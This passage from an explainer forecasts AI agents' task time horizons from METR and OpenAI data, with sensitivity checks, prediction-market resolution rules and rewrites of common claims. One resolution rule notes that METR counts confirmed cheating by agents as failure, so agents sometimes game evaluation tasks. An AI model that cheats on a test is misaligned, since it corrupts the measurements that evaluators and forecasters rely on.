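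The table's weakest assumption is that the 80% horizon on real work doubles at one of these three rates. In the OpenAI data, that horizon barely rose between March and October. At that pace, each doubling would take almost two years, and agents would not reach 40 hours until about 2040. However, a change of three percentage points in one October success rate would have reduced the implied doubling time to about six months. The 2040 estimate is far too sensitive to be the central forecast, but it is a good reason to assign some probability to outcomes outside the table.

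If the forecaster sets aside 15% for such an agent arriving after 2031 or never, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 falls to 32%. The median stays in January 2029.

Growth could also speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months, an agent that begins at 14 minutes would reach 40 hours in July 2028 instead of February 2029.

### What would show the forecast to be wrong?

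By November 2027, the best public 50% horizon should be about 270 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, 140 hours if it doubles every five, and 90 hours if it doubles every seven. An estimate of 140 hours wouldn't settle which rate is right, because individual estimates are too uncertain, but an estimate of 40 hours would be too low for all three.

OpenAI's own figures are a more direct check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) stresses that the task bands depend on estimated human effort, but the figures can still track change if OpenAI keeps estimating in the same way. On tasks of four to eight hours, the odds of unaided success rose 3.6-fold between March and October. If they keep rising at that rate, agents will succeed on 80% of these tasks in about September 2027.

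The middle path in the table, which starts at 65 minutes and doubles every five months, reaches the same milestone in about November 2027. A path that starts at 14 minutes and doubles at the same pace reaches it in October 2028. A success rate still below 60% at the end of 2027 would therefore be evidence for the later dates. This test works only if OpenAI publishes the figure again and its researchers keep delegating a similar mix of tasks.

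### Writing a question that someone can resolve

A forecast about METR's measurements also has to account for changes to the test. The January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 2.3 hours to 3.6. A question about whether any model released by August 2025 would reach three hours could have resolved "no" at the time and "yes" after the revision, with no change in the model. METR concluded from the revision that it is important to define the population of tasks whose difficulty a suite is meant to represent.

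Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a play-money market on the best-fit doubling time as of December 31. In an undated snapshot, traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months and a 5% chance to one above seven. The market uses the fitting method from an AI Digest survey. Specifying the method prevents ambiguity, because METR's January fits would fall into three different answer brackets depending on whether the line started in 2019, 2023 or 2024.

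The market's rules also allow a new suite if it is a clear successor with comparable difficulty at the same horizon length. TH2 is the obvious candidate, but whether its difficulty is comparable is a matter of judgment unless METR runs the same models on both suites and publishes both sets of horizons.

Another live question, Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, is whether METR will estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. Traders put the chance at 86% in a similar snapshot. The outcome could depend on how METR draws the curve. The 27-hour model's 80% horizon would be 2.6 hours if its success curve had the same shape as that of Claude Opus 4.6, but about 5.4 hours if METR gave all models one shared slope.

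The wording also misstates the condition as 80% reliability on tasks that take experts three hours *or more*. A model with a three-hour 80% horizon would be less than 80% reliable on the longer tasks.

Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* had a clause allowing the question to resolve "N/A", which referred to METR's mid-2025 estimates. In the comments, one trader expected that outcome because the suite could no longer measure the best models. Someone also posted a rough poll of METR staff in the comments. On average, respondents gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. The November figure of 27 hours falls between those two thresholds.

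Those probabilities were conditional on METR reporting a comparable measure, and the respondents put the chance of an unambiguous resolution at only about 60%. Multiplying the 29% conditional probability of a horizon above 32 hours by that 60% gives about a 17% chance that METR would report a comparable horizon above 32 hours.

A saturated test can still resolve a question about a minimum. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it could not find an upper limit to the model's capabilities with its 38 hard tasks, and would have needed more of them to establish one by testing alone. It judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Such results might settle whether the model's time horizon is at least 20 hours, but not whether it is between 20 and 40 hours.

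For the test-suite part of the worked forecast, a resolution rule could read as follows:

- The question resolves "yes" if METR publishes an 80% horizon of at least 40 hours by June 30, 2029, for a model released to the public by December 31, 2028.
- The horizon must come from TH2 or from a successor on which METR has re-estimated at least three models with TH2 horizons. If the median ratio between the new and old horizons differs from 1 by more than 25%, the threshold changes by the same ratio.
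- METR's usual treatment of cheating applies, so confirmed cheats count as failures.
- If METR says the suite cannot measure the model reliably, the lower end of the confidence interval must be at least 40 hours.
- If METR has published no qualifying 80% horizon for a model released in 2028, the question resolves "N/A". Otherwise it resolves "no".

The six-month grace period allows for the delay before METR publishes a new model's horizon.

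### Combining horizons with other evidence

Task horizons give a forecaster a starting level, but they are a poor guide to how much work a company will hand over to agents. Malo and colleagues don't infer one directly from the other. They divide their argument into steps that can fail separately, asking whether agents are improving, whether people are building more software, whether that software competes with commercial products, whether anyone uses it, and whether companies buy less commercial software as a result. For each step, they name evidence that would count against it. For example, a lengthening doubling time would count against the first step, and unchanged software spending would count against the last.

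The evidence for the early links looks strong, but the evidence for the last is mixed. Commercial software gained share in US investment, but in a survey of organisations, 32% of respondents said theirs had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the software with agents. Malo and colleagues therefore call their capability projection an extrapolation, not a forecast that customers will switch.

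Their doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, almost the same as METR's 131. They calculated it from METR's horizons, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

A simple formula shows how little extra information correlated indicators provide. If n indicators are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as good as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent indicators. With a correlation of 0.8, four indicators are worth about 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about two.

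Most capability measures are probably closer to the first case. For example, the three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover the same two fields, programming and mathematics. METR's assessment of Anthropic also relies partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI, and OpenAI includes its own version among the research outputs in its November report. Mowshowitz's long discussion of the METR assessment interprets the same measurements. Counting all of these as separate signs of acceleration would make the case for it look much stronger than it is.

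A forecaster can take the starting level from METR's horizons. When the task suite is saturated, they can use the ECI to check whether the pace has changed, counting roughly five points as one doubling. They shouldn't also take the level from the ECI, because converting an index into hours adds another uncertain step. They can then use workplace data to estimate the gap between performance on the test and on the job.

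Usage data need particular care. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports on individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The share who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold over roughly the first half of 2026. This shows that people asked for more ambitious work. It doesn't show how often the agent succeeded, or how often each user made such requests, since one request was enough to be counted.

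Controlled trials are the best evidence on time saved, because users don't choose which AI they get. In METR's November pilot, everyone had the same task, so differences in which tasks people chose to delegate could not explain the 1.8-fold speed-up. That result belongs in a forecast of how much faster people will work. Using it to shorten the horizon's doubling time as well would count the model's improvement twice.

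The worked forecast still partly has this problem, because its 14-minute starting level and five-month doubling time both come from OpenAI's data. If OpenAI's classifier misjudged the length of long tasks, both numbers would be wrong. A second company's data on the same kind of work would improve the forecast more than another coding benchmark would.

### Common claims, rewritten

The same details turn loose statements into ones that the data support.

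| Common claim | A statement the data support |
|---|---|
| "AI doubles in ability every four months." | On METR's checkable tasks, mostly in software, the length of task that the best public agents complete half the time has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. On tasks of a fixed length, one doubling might raise success from 50% to 60%. |
| "AI can now do a week's work." | The best public agents complete about half of well-specified software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer 27 hours. At 80% success, the length is probably between 3 and 9 hours. |
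| "AI can work on its own for 27 hours." | The best public agents complete about half of the test tasks that take a person 27 hours. The figure is not the agents' running time. |
| "Agents do almost half the research at OpenAI." | In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated, without human intervention. The figure leaves out the work that researchers kept for themselves. |
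| "AI will do a year's work by 2028." | If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents will complete half of 2,000-hour tasks of METR's kind in late 2028. At seven months per doubling, the date is mid-2030. |
| "The new model is 20% better than the last one." | The new model's measured horizon is 20% longer, which is too small a difference for METR's test to show that it is more capable. |
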